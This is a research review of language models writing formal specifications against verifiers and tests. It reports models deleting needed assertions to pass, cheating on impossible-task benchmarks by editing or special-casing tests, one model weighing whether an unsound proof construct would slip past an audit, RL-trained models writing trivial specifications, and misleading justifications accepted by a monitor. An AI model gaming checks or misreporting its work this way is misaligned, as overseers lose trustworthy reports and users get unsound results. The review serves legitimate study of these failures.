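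The researchers removed all annotations from 110 Dafny programs except the assertions that check test results, and asked models to restore the rest. Running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in parallel and choosing the better output each time solved 47.3% of the programs on the first attempt, 94.5% within five attempts and 98.2% within eight. Five independent attempts without error messages solved only 57.3%.

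They also compared the pre- and postconditions with those written by experts. In 106 of the 110 programs, the two were logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strong, and three had preconditions that admitted too many inputs, such as an empty array. In the terms used here, all four specifications were *stronger* than the requirement, as one would expect from a loop in which a weak specification fails.

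The comparison came after a clean-up step that removes pieces of the generated annotations one by one and keeps each removal if the program still verifies. Without test assertions, such a step could remove needed postconditions.

It is less clear how often the tests were decisive. Claude Opus 4.5 had 165 failed attempts, excluding syntax errors and timeouts. In seven of them, the body verified and only the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition. A loop with the verifier alone would have accepted all seven. In one example, the contract for a search method described what -1 and non-negative results mean but did not exclude results below -1. The researchers do not report whether the model dropped a clause in these attempts or never wrote it. The count may also be low because the model could read the tests, which showed it what the contract had to imply.

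Even with postconditions protected like this, the model can still cheat in other ways. The repair prompt told models not to delete the test assertions, insert unproved assumptions or switch off the termination check. The researchers still recommend inspecting the results by hand.

In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) used an oracle that lies between a verifier and a test suite. GPT-5.4 drafted a specification for a Java method from its signature, its tests, and records of what the method did during those tests, without access to the method's code. A bounded model checker, JJBMC, then searched for an execution of the code that violated the draft, following each loop for at most five passes.

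On `Max`, such a checker should avoid both errors described above. It needs no invariant, so a missing one can't cause it to reject A2. It would reject A4 because [-1] is among the inputs it checks. It is not sound, however, because it would pass an assertion that fails only on arrays longer than those it checks.

A second check tested whether the draft allowed every recorded run. Both checks reject false postconditions, and the second also rejects a precondition that excludes a recorded call. But neither rejects a weak postcondition, so `ensures true` would pass both. Liu and colleagues say a specification's strength needs a separate assessment.

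Of 22 methods, 11 ended with a specification that passed, seven on the first attempt. Nine failed because the draft used notation that JJBMC does not support. In the remaining two, JJBMC reported a violation but returned an empty counterexample, so the model had no information about what was wrong. A bounded checker's advantage over a failed proof is that it can provide a concrete counterexample.

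One of the successful revisions looks like a sacrifice. The method converts a temperature from Celsius and returns the results in an array. The model first wrote

`\result[0] == celsius + 273.15`

JJBMC rejected this because the expression reads an array element without establishing that the array exists and has one. The model's revision was

`(\result != null && \result.length >= 1) ==> \result[0] == celsius + 273.15`

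A method that returns an empty array satisfies the new clause. Unless another clause specifies the array's length, the model loosened a valid and needed assertion in response to a rejection. It could have kept the guarantee by joining all three conditions with `&&`, which also prevents the unsafe access.

Liu and colleagues present this as a typical refinement, not as a loss. (They write that the check against the code failed, but their results table records the failure under the check against recorded runs.) This is only one case, but unlike the results of Wang and colleagues, it shows the same postcondition before and after a rejection. The assertion was true, and it was rejected because the clause was badly written, like those in Zhang and Zhai's sample, not because an invariant was missing.

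### A parallel in ordinary code

Functional tests rarely exercise some necessary parts of a program, such as a check that a file path is safe. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to these parts when a model repeatedly revises a program to improve it. They ran 96 chains of revisions with GPT-4o. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains contained more vulnerabilities than the original program. When the prompts explicitly asked for better security, 28.6% still did.

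A static analyser can miss the removal of a security check, because it looks for known patterns of dangerous code and the deletion may leave no such pattern behind. Chen and colleagues found that rejecting any revision in which the analyser finds a new vulnerability raised the rate of these hidden losses from 12.5% to 20.8%. Their own system first lists the program's security checks and then rejects revisions that remove one, which brought the rate down to 2.1%. It also runs tests and limits the size of each edit, so the list may not account for the whole drop.

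The deleted path check resembles a deleted A2, because the program still passes every test the loop runs. The results are consistent with the idea that when an oracle detects only some losses, the losses it misses become more common. The parallel is limited because the models were editing code rather than a specification, the revisions responded to new tasks as well as to rejections, and a language model reviewed the final programs for hidden losses.

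### An experiment that compares the oracles

None of the studies described here tests the same models on the same tasks with both a test suite and a sound verifier. Comparing results across studies can't isolate the oracle's effect, because the languages, models and types of feedback also differ.

| Study | Language | What rejects a false clause | What rejects a weak postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
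| Le and colleagues | Python | Tests | Mutants |
| Ye and colleagues (VeriSpecGen) | Lean | Tests with right outputs | Tests with wrong outputs |
| *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* | Dafny | Verifier | Test assertions that the verifier must prove |
| Liu and colleagues | Java | Bounded checker and recorded runs | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | C | Verifier | A model acting as judge |

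A direct test of the prediction needs four kinds of feedback: tests, a verifier, both, and the uninformative feedback of the control loop described earlier. Each task could be a Dafny program with an English description, a reference specification, and correct code that the model may not edit. For each task, all four conditions should start from the same first draft. The tests should contain only correct outputs, since incorrect ones would penalise weak specifications. Dafny can check each clause on a recorded input and output, as in Lahiri's method, which keeps the notation the same across conditions.

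The test suite and the verifier have to give equally precise error messages. If the tests identified the failing clause and the verifier reported only a failed proof, the experiment would compare error messages as well as oracles.

When the code is correct and each input has a single right answer, adding tests to a verifier doesn't change which drafts pass. If a clause fails on a recorded output, the program violates that clause, so a sound verifier would reject the clause too. But the tests do add information, because a clause that fails a test is false, while one that passes all the tests and fails only the proof may be true. If models use this information, they should delete fewer valid clauses with both oracles than with the verifier alone.

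| Feedback | Predicted loss of valid and needed clauses | Predicted invalid clauses in specifications that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Slightly above the uninformative condition | Those that no test exposes |
| Verifier | Highest | None |
| Both | Below the verifier alone, if models use the tests as evidence | None |
| Uninformative | Chance losses only | No pass to earn, so whatever chance revisions leave |

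The researchers would score each assertion separately. The sacrifice rate counts only clauses in rejected drafts, and the two oracles reject different drafts, so the rate alone could be misleading. The researchers should also report what share of the valid and needed clauses in the shared first drafts is missing at the end, because this measure has the same denominator in every condition.

An experiment would need about 200 of these clauses per condition to distinguish a 20% loss rate from a 10% one, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The real number would be higher because clauses from the same program are not independent.

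A verifier may lead models to delete more valid clauses than a test suite does because it rejects true clauses it can't prove. To test this, researchers could supply all the loop invariants in half of the tasks, so that the verifier can prove every valid clause, and withhold one in the other half. If the explanation is right, the extra deletions should mostly disappear when the invariants are complete. If they remain, models are probably deleting valid clauses for some other reason, such as rewriting the whole specification after any failure.

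## Does the model know that the assertion it removed was needed?

The sacrifice rate counts a lost assertion the same way whether the model removed A2 to get a pass, lost track of it, or came to regard it as false. These cases need different remedies. Repeating the requirement may help a model that has lost track of A2, but not one that removes it to get a pass.

"Know" is hard to apply to a language model, so this section replaces it with tests that a model can fail. Here, a model knows that an assertion is needed if it can use that fact in some task. This definition does not cover intent or inner experience. The example is the sacrifice described earlier, in which the model deletes A2 from `Max` after a missing loop invariant makes its proof fail.

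### Five tests

The weakest evidence that the model knew A2 was needed is that it wrote A2 in an earlier draft. The same is true of every model that removes one of its own clauses, so it can't distinguish one explanation from another. Models also write clauses that are redundant, like A3, or false, like A4. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models resolve real software issues and prove their solutions, a model had to specify a date check that can fail in two ways. An axiom in its specification distinguished the two failures, but its postconditions treated them as one outcome. The model misread the task in the same way in another run, which suggests a stable misunderstanding rather than a slip.

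Another test is to give a fresh session of the same model the English requirement and the weakened specification, and ask what is missing. If it answers that the result must occur in the array, it can recognise the gap. But the question implies that something is missing, and the fresh session has never seen the rejection, so the answer shows what the model could have worked out but not whether that knowledge influenced the deletion. *SpecAgent* (2026) includes a similar question in its loop. After verification, the agent looks for weak or missing properties, such as incomplete postconditions and overly restrictive preconditions. The agent also sees the editing history, so it could give a right answer simply by repeating a clause from an earlier draft.

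A harder task is to produce a witness. The model receives the weakened specification and must write a program that satisfies it but violates the requirement. If only A1 is left, returning the maximum plus one is a right answer, and a verifier can confirm that this program satisfies A1 and violates A2. *DafnyCert* (2026) uses a related check that needs no reference specification. If two implementations verify against the same specification but return different outputs for the same valid input, the specification is weak. (This assumes that each input has only one right answer.)

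The appendix of *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) contains a prompt much like this test. It gives a model a task in English and a weakened Verus contract, and asks for an expression that verifies under the contract but does the wrong thing. But the prompt also states that the contract has been deliberately weakened and lists examples of wrong behaviour, so a right answer shows only that the model can find a gap when told there is one. A fairer version would include some harmless deletions, such as deleting A3, and accept "no wrong program exists" as an answer.

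The most direct evidence of a trade-off would be a sentence in the model's written reasoning such as "the result must be in the array, but I can't prove it, so I'll drop the clause." If the reasoning doesn't mention A2, that is much weaker evidence that the model didn't know A2 was needed, because models' written reasoning leaves out some of what influences them.

Finally, the experimenter can remove the oracle. Once the specification passes, the experimenter tells the model that no verifier will check the next version and asks for the specification that best captures the requirement. If the model restores A2, it still had access to that assertion and may have left it out because of the oracle. However, any further request might prompt the model to reread the requirement and add A2, so a comparison group should get the same request but be told that the verifier will run again. The difference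 between the two restoration rates estimates the oracle's influence.

### Rival explanations

At least five explanations fit the deletion of A2, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Answer about A2 in the same session | With the oracle gone | What should reduce the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate trade-off | States A2 and can produce a witness | Restores A2 | A way to report the problem instead of passing |
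| Changed belief | Calls A2 false | Leaves A2 out | Evidence that the code satisfies A2 |
| Forgetting over a long context | Omits A2 | Leaves A2 out unless it rereads the requirement | Repeating the requirement before each revision |
| Misread error message | States A2 but gives the wrong reason for the rejection | May restore or reword A2 | A clearer message |
| Random rewriting | States A2 | Restores A2 as often as with the oracle present | Smaller edits in place of full rewrites |

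A model can have some reason to change its belief about A2. Verifiers reject false clauses, so a rejection is some evidence that A2 is false, though a model that takes it as proof has made an ordinary mistake. The explanations can also combine, since a model might misread the message and conclude from it that the clause is false.

Random rewriting is the easiest explanation to rule out, because it would remove needed assertions as often after the uninformative feedback described earlier as after a real rejection. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* shows how to test such causes in closed models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. It used resampling to establish which actions of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro affected their later behaviour in games against a computer. In a specification loop, one could save the conversation just before the deletion and generate the next revision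 50 times with the rejection and 50 times without it. If A2 disappeared in 20 revisions with the rejection and 5 without, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the experiment with a clearer message or the requirement restated would test the other explanations.

### A model that recognised an unsound proof

The closest published example of a model's reasoning while working with a verifier concerns proofs rather than postconditions. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to write verified programs for specifications the models were not allowed to change. An audit compared each submission with the original specification and searched for unsound constructs, which make a verifier accept a claim without proof.

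In one of the nine episodes in the paper's appendix, the task happened to be impossible. A method had to return a natural number whose square lies strictly between two given numbers, and no such number exists for 4 and 8. The model worked this out and wrote in a comment that no implementation is correct for all inputs. It then submitted a version with an unsound construct. The verifier accepted this version, but the audit rejected it. In the next turn, the model considered whether a similar construct would get past the audit, though it also wrote that using one to prove something untrue is generally considered unsound. It reached its length limit before submitting anything else.

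The model recognised the problem and still considered a way around it. Ma and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The episode comes from an evaluation of the 35-billion-parameter model after 20 training steps, whereas their main runs at that size lasted 110 to 185 steps. Early in training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. For the largest model on Dafny programs, the failure rate later fell to near zero. These figures don't measure awareness, because accidental changes also fail the audit.

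The model had no way to report that the task was impossible, and it would have lost points for submitting nothing. It could not change the specification, so the episode is evidence that it knew a proof was unsound, but not that it knew a deleted postcondition was needed.

In the same episode, the model misread the audit's message. It wrote that the unsound construct was the only issue, but the audit had also reported that the submission left out a method from the original file.

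Another episode looks like an accident. The model's reasoning was about adding a loop invariant and never proposed removing anything, but its submission was almost empty. The entire specification was gone, and the verifier accepted it. The model restored the missing clauses after the audit listed them. This would not count as passing the restoration test, since the model only had to follow the audit's instructions.

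### Tests that contradict the requirement

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately makes coding tasks impossible by changing the tests of two benchmarks so that they contradict the stated requirement. The "one-off" version alters one expected output, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A correct program fails in both versions, so a model that passes has violated the requirement.

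GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses issues from real software projects. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of shorter programming problems. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the altered test, returned different results on successive calls, or redefined when two values count as equal.

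Passing a test that conflicts with the specification proves that the program violates the specification, but not that the model noticed the conflict. The effect of changing the prompt is better evidence of that. On LiveCodeBench tasks with such conflicts, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change reduced o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. GPT-5 could evidently detect most of the conflicts when told to look for them, but it's less clear whether it had detected them under the first prompt.

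Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Letting models flag a task for human attention had a much larger effect on some of them. It lowered GPT-5's rate on these tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. We would expect the large drops if the models were making a deliberate trade-off, but offering the option also gives them a hint that a task may be faulty.

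The exact rates may be off because some of the benchmark's altered test files were broken, for example because they did not compile. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks for this reason.

### Results on 2026 models

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat on this kind of task. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

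Forgetting and misreading are therefore unlikely to explain most of this cheating. But a model can recognise the conflict without knowing whether the specification or the tests should take priority. The instructions said both that the function should follow the specification and that the task would be accepted once all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority, none of seven models cheated in any of 280 episodes. Many of the earlier violations may have happened because the models treated the tests as the final authority. A model in a specification loop could treat the verifier in the same way.

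Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a similar effect in the opposite direction. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked on problems with a faulty test. Four of 68 cheated when instructed not to, compared with 30 of 68 when the prompt also included a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That statement contained no new information about the requirement, so it probably changed what the agents did with the knowledge they had.

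In another experiment, Vaid showed agents a teammate's accepted cheat, with or without a note admitting that the test was faulty. The note lowered cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of GPT-4.1's cheating may have come from trusting the test, as the changed-belief explanation predicts, but the note might also have made the cheat look less acceptable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

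OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a related evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is the company's own result, and it concerns whether an agent stays within limits on where it may act, not whether it keeps a requirement.

### Carrying the design over to specifications

For `Max`, one altered test would be enough. An expected output of 6 for [2, 5] satisfies A1 and A3 but violates A2, so any specification that keeps A2 fails. An expected output of 2 satisfies A2 but violates A1. The researchers can therefore choose which assertion prevents a pass.

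The model would receive the English requirement, a statement that the requirement takes priority over the tests, and a way to report a conflict. Any specification that passed would then have lost a guarantee or never had it. All runs could start from a draft that contains A1 and A2 to separate these cases. Zhong and colleagues checked their SWE-bench tasks by confirming that the original solution fails the altered tests. The equivalent check here is to confirm that the reference specification fails, and that it passes once the targeted assertion is removed.

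A sound verifier can't give a false result for [2, 5], so the verifier version has to alter the code instead. If `Max` returns the maximum plus one and the model isn't allowed to edit it, a specification with A2 can pass only if it narrows the precondition or includes an unsound construct. Wang and colleagues used incorrect programs of this kind, but did not test whether the models knew which assertion was missing.

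How a model passes is also evidence of whether it knew A2 was needed. Deleting A2 fits all five explanations. But if a model kept A2 and added a guard that exempts only the array [2, 5], much like the programs that recognised an altered test, forgetting and random rewriting would be poor explanations, because the assertion would hold for every other array. The model might still believe that the test describes a genuine exception.

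After each pass, the researchers would ask for a witness and then run the restoration test, in separate copies of the conversation so that one doesn't influence the other. They would do the same with unaltered tests, to see how often the model loses A2 when nothing prevents it from keeping A2.

### Can written reasoning serve as evidence?

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its output. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put cues into multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1's explanation described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models were more faithful than older ones, but not entirely faithful.

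If omissions are as common in specification loops, a trace that never mentions A2 is weak evidence that the model forgot it. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier tests that reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. The problem may be growing, as a commentary on OpenAI's latest system card, also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

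A model's written justification can also mislead. One *ImpossibleBench* task required the model to stop using outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the outdated value. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the outdated value and justified this as backward compatibility. Another model, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Claude deliberately constructed the justification or misunderstood the task.

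Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing or removing the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several such checks, including asking for an answer without reasoning and inserting a mistake into the reasoning. For `Max`, researchers could insert the false statement that A1 implies A2. If the model then deletes A2 no more often than before, its reasoning about redundancy probably has little effect on the deletion.

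*Position* (2026) describes testing a model's explanation by changing the factor its reasoning presents as decisive and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if the model writes that it removed A2 because the verifier could not prove it, a researcher can supply the missing invariant and keep the rest of the run the same. If the model still deletes A2, it had some other reason.

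The witness and restoration tests don't rely on the model's explanation. Whether a program that returns the maximum plus one satisfies A1 and violates A2 doesn't depend on what the model writes about it. Vaid makes a similar point about the cheating experiments. Agents often cited a teammate's accepted cheat as their reason for copying it, but written reasoning can omit the actual causes, so experiments that changed only the label on the cheat are stronger evidence than those stated reasons.

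Behavioural tests also have limits. A model that produces a witness may have worked it out only when asked, and one that fails may know the requirement but be poor at writing programs. The restoration test compares rates over many runs, so it can show that the oracle suppresses A2 but not why A2 was lost in a particular run. Written reasoning is still useful for choosing which of the five explanations to test first.

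### Which tests have been run on specification loops?

No study described so far has applied the separate question, the witness test or the restoration test to an assertion that a model had just removed after a rejection. The altered assertions in *LiveFMBench* came from single prompts, before any rejection. The earlier-draft test requires only the logs, but every sacrifice passes it.

The critique step in *SpecAgent* comes closest to addressing whether a model knows that an assertion it removed was needed. The step checks what is missing from a specification, but it does so to improve the specification, not to test what the model knew when writing it.

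The prompt in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* comes closest to the witness test, but it describes the weakening to the model in advance. For written reasoning, the episodes from Ma and colleagues are the closest evidence from a verifier loop. None of these studies includes a close equivalent of the restoration test, although it would be easy to run. It needs only one more request at the end of an existing loop and a comparison group in which the model expects the verifier to check its answer.

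## Does training against a verifier make weak specifications more likely?

A repair loop changes a single answer, but reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, making the kinds of answers that earned high rewards in training more likely on later tasks. If weak specifications pass more often than strong ones, a trained model may write them on the first attempt. The verifier then accepts them without a repair round, so no clause is removed and the sacrifice rate defined earlier records no loss.

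The experiments below mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and each answer gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

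Suppose a model writes eight specifications for `Max` and earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Four contain only A1, and all of them pass. The other four include A2, but only one passes, because the other three lack the third loop invariant. Each pass has an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages add up to −3.1 for the specifications with A2 and +3.1 for those without it, so on balance the update discourages A2, although A2 is true. The update also encourages the one draft that has both A2 and its invariant, so training could still end with the strong specification. If all eight had passed, every advantage would be zero. A reward for passing therefore favours weak specifications only while strong ones fail more often than weak ones.

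A model that writes the specification can raise its reward by requiring less of the program. If the specification is fixed, the model can only exploit gaps that are already there. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), for example, one model writes specifications and another has to write programs that satisfy them.

### Models that write their own specifications

*Re:Form* provides the most direct evidence. It first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 Dafny programs with specifications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. One version rewarded only valid syntax and passing the verifier. Another also rewarded specifications at least as strong as the reference, meaning that the precondition allows every input the reference allows and the postcondition implies the reference's postcondition.

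The table gives results for 512 held-out programs. The first number in each cell is the percentage of specifications that passed the verifier, and the second is the percentage that were at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for passing | Reward for passing and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
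| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

Rewarding the 14B model for passing raised its pass rate by almost 30 percentage points, but raised its share of strong specifications, those that match the reference's strength, by only three. If every strong specification also passed, the share that passed without being strong rose from 28.7% to 55.3%. For the smallest model, that share rose from 15.6% to 72.1%.

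The researchers report that the model left out clauses it could not verify and wrote trivial ones, such as `ensures "abc" == "abc"`. In one task, a method had to find the cell of a grid that contains the letter "p". The specification from the model trained only to pass required each coordinate to be between −1 and n−1, so a method that always returns (0, 0) would satisfy it. The specification from the model trained for strength, as printed, has one clause for when both coordinates are −1 and another for when neither is. A method that always returns (−1, 0) satisfies both clauses, although the paper presents this specification as strictly stronger than the reference.

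The share of strong specifications was slightly higher after training at every size, so these results do not show that the models stopped writing strong specifications they could write before. The weak ones may mostly have replaced failures. But the paper says that this share kept falling while the model trained on the verifier's verdict alone, so it may have risen early and then declined. The comparison with the reference also depends on Dafny, which may fail to prove that a strong specification implies the reference.

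Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, started from the same fine-tuned models and got a different result. Their reward has four parts: 0.05 for an answer that contains Dafny code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. Under this scheme, an empty specification that verifies would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues give zero to trivial specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. (The training system in *AuXSpec* (2026) similarly ignores tests such as `#guard true`, which pass without checking anything the model wrote.)

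Before reinforcement learning, specifications from the 1.5B model rejected 17.8% of wrong outputs. This rose to 19.1% after training without the last part of the reward, and to 22.2% after training with the full reward. Rewarding verification passes therefore did not weaken the specifications here, but the penalty for trivial ones apparently stayed in place. The measure also seems to include specifications that fail verification, because a version trained without the verification reward scored highest, at 29.4%, but passed less often than the model before reinforcement learning. If so, a false clause could raise the score, as A4 did in an earlier example.

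Huang and colleagues also found a limit to rewarding models for matching the reference specification. In one task, a method reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference requires only that a result of "found" be true. A model trained to match the reference added that the method must report an item in the first position. This was enough for full credit, but the specification still accepted a method that misses the item anywhere else in the list.

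### Training on repairs

In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the repair task itself. The model writes specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. Each specification defines a system's initial states and possible steps, and declares properties that must hold in every reachable state. A model checker called TLC searches those states for violations. The declared properties, which TLA+ users call invariants, serve as postconditions here.

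A model that repairs a specification can replace the property with `TRUE`, the counterpart of `ensures true`. Spencer and colleagues describe this as a tautological escape route that proof repair does not have. A model that repairs a rejected proof still has to prove the theorem it was given.

To close this gap, they grade outputs in four tiers. Bronze outputs do not parse, Silver ones parse but fail TLC, and Gold ones pass it. A Diamond output must also pass a mutation test, in which a tool slightly changes the property and TLC must then find a violation. For example, if a counter n cycles through 0, 1 and 2, the property that n lies between 0 and 2 passes this test, because when the tool raises the lower bound to 1, TLC reports the state n = 0 as a violation.

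This test is weaker than the mutant tests described earlier, because the tool changes the property instead of the program. A violation shows only that the *changed* property is false. For example, one of the listed changes turns `=` into `≠`, so the tautology `n = n` would become `n ≠ n`, TLC would report a violation, and the output would reach Diamond.

Spencer and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1,053 Diamond examples, then used GRPO to train it to repair broken specifications from earlier attempts, with 42 pairs of a broken version and its repair. They chose repairs because when every attempt at a new specification fails, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. The reward was 0.1 for reaching Silver, another 0.3 for Gold, and another 0.6 for Diamond. For comparison, they trained a second version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better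 and worse outputs.

| Stage | Passed TLC, of 30 problems | Reached Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 7 | 6 |
| After fine-tuning and repair training | 9 | 9 |

Only one specification passed TLC but failed the mutation test, and it came from the DPO version. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the final model does not exploit always-true properties. But the reward was highest for Diamond outputs, so the experiment does not show what a model would learn if it were rewarded only for passing TLC. The original model passed on none of the problems, so there is no earlier rate of tautologies for comparison. Most Diamond outputs also followed one template, a small system with a simple range for its variables, and the researchers acknowledge that their test misses properties that are true and non-trivial but not very informative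 about the protocol.

Training the model on repairs did not make it good at them. Given TLC's error messages and further attempts, it still solved 9 of the 30 problems and repeated the same wrong structure each time.

### Models that must satisfy a fixed specification

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7B Qwen model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The reward was 1 for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that only compiled. Changing any `requires` or `ensures` clause made the reward 0, so the model could not gain by weakening the specification.

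On 265 held-out programming problems, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 53.9% by the end of training. Programs earned partial credit for compiling, so the reward at the best checkpoint implies that between 53.4% and 58.1% of them verified.

Some of these programs did not solve the problem. In one task, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model returned 0. That program meets the specification without solving the problem, so the specification is too weak. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the remaining area of a farm, and the model called it. Tan treats both as specification hacking, but the second specification is not weak, because it determines the answer exactly and the program returns that answer. The task was too easy to test whether the model could work out the formula.

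The weak specifications here were already in the data, and training made the model better at exploiting them. Tan found the examples by inspecting the outputs for five tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from such exploits.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks from the whole benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. The table shows average reward for the first two runs and the share of tasks solved for the third.

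| Run | Model | Attempts per task | Start | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7B | 1 | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks | 7B | 1 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, with verifier feedback | 30B | Up to 4 | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

On the filtered tasks, the 30B model improved from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis summarises the result as a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but those are the final figures of two separate runs that differ in model size, number of attempts and measure. Neither pair is comparable with the rise from 2.2% to 58.1%, because the tasks are different. The original tasks all came from the APPS collection. The filter kept only 196 of those 677 tasks, and the filtered set also draws on seven other sources. We also can't tell from the lower scores how many of the original passes were exploits, because the filter removed easy tasks along with faulty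 ones.

The third run trained the model in a repair loop but mainly improved its first attempts. In 320 logged validation episodes, the model solved 87 tasks on the first attempt and only 3 of the other 233 on later attempts. In 293 of the 558 logged training episodes with a failed first attempt, the model later reduced its code to empty or nearly empty. In one of these, it first wrote a full loop whose invariant Dafny could not establish, then replaced the code with almost nothing instead of repairing the invariant. The model was deleting code rather than assertions, and these deletions did not lead to a pass.

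### When the reward is higher than the answer deserves

A reward based only on passing overrates weak specifications. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of training a model on a reward that overrates some answers. The paper calls a verifier "optimistic" if it scores answers above their true value on average.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen model to explain why an access rule allows or blocks an action. Each rule uses up to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and the explanation should cite the features that led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible inputs, so a program can compute exactly which features determine each decision. The true score is high if an explanation cites these features and no others. The model was trained for 150 steps on either the true score or one of several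 degraded versions of it. Its true score before this training was 0.731.

| Training reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 0.714 |

(Two scores mean two runs.)

The second reward has no penalty for citing irrelevant features. In the first run with it, the verifier's score on held-out rules was 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. This exploit adds superfluous features, which the verifier does not penalize. It is the opposite of deleting a clause from a specification, which works because a program verifier does not check for missing clauses.

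With the last reward in the table, almost every answer contained the right decision, so the rewards within a group were identical and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. This is like the case in which all eight specifications for `Max` pass. Training on a verifier's verdict could likewise stop favouring weak specifications once nearly every specification passes, but it would not restore clauses the model had already learned to omit.

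Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the second reward in ten runs on another implementation. In every run, the model trained on this reward ended with a lower true score than one trained on the exact score, and in seven runs the gap exceeded two standard errors. The gap was much smaller than before, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218. The experiment is indirect evidence about specifications because the models explained decisions and did not write or repair assertions.

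### Measuring the change in a trained model

None of these studies measures how often the same model removes needed assertions to pass a verifier before and after training. *Re:Form* and Huang and colleagues compare the strength of whole specifications before and after training, but they don't track how a model revises a rejected draft. Spencer and colleagues trained on rejected drafts, but they report only the tier of each result, not which properties the model kept.

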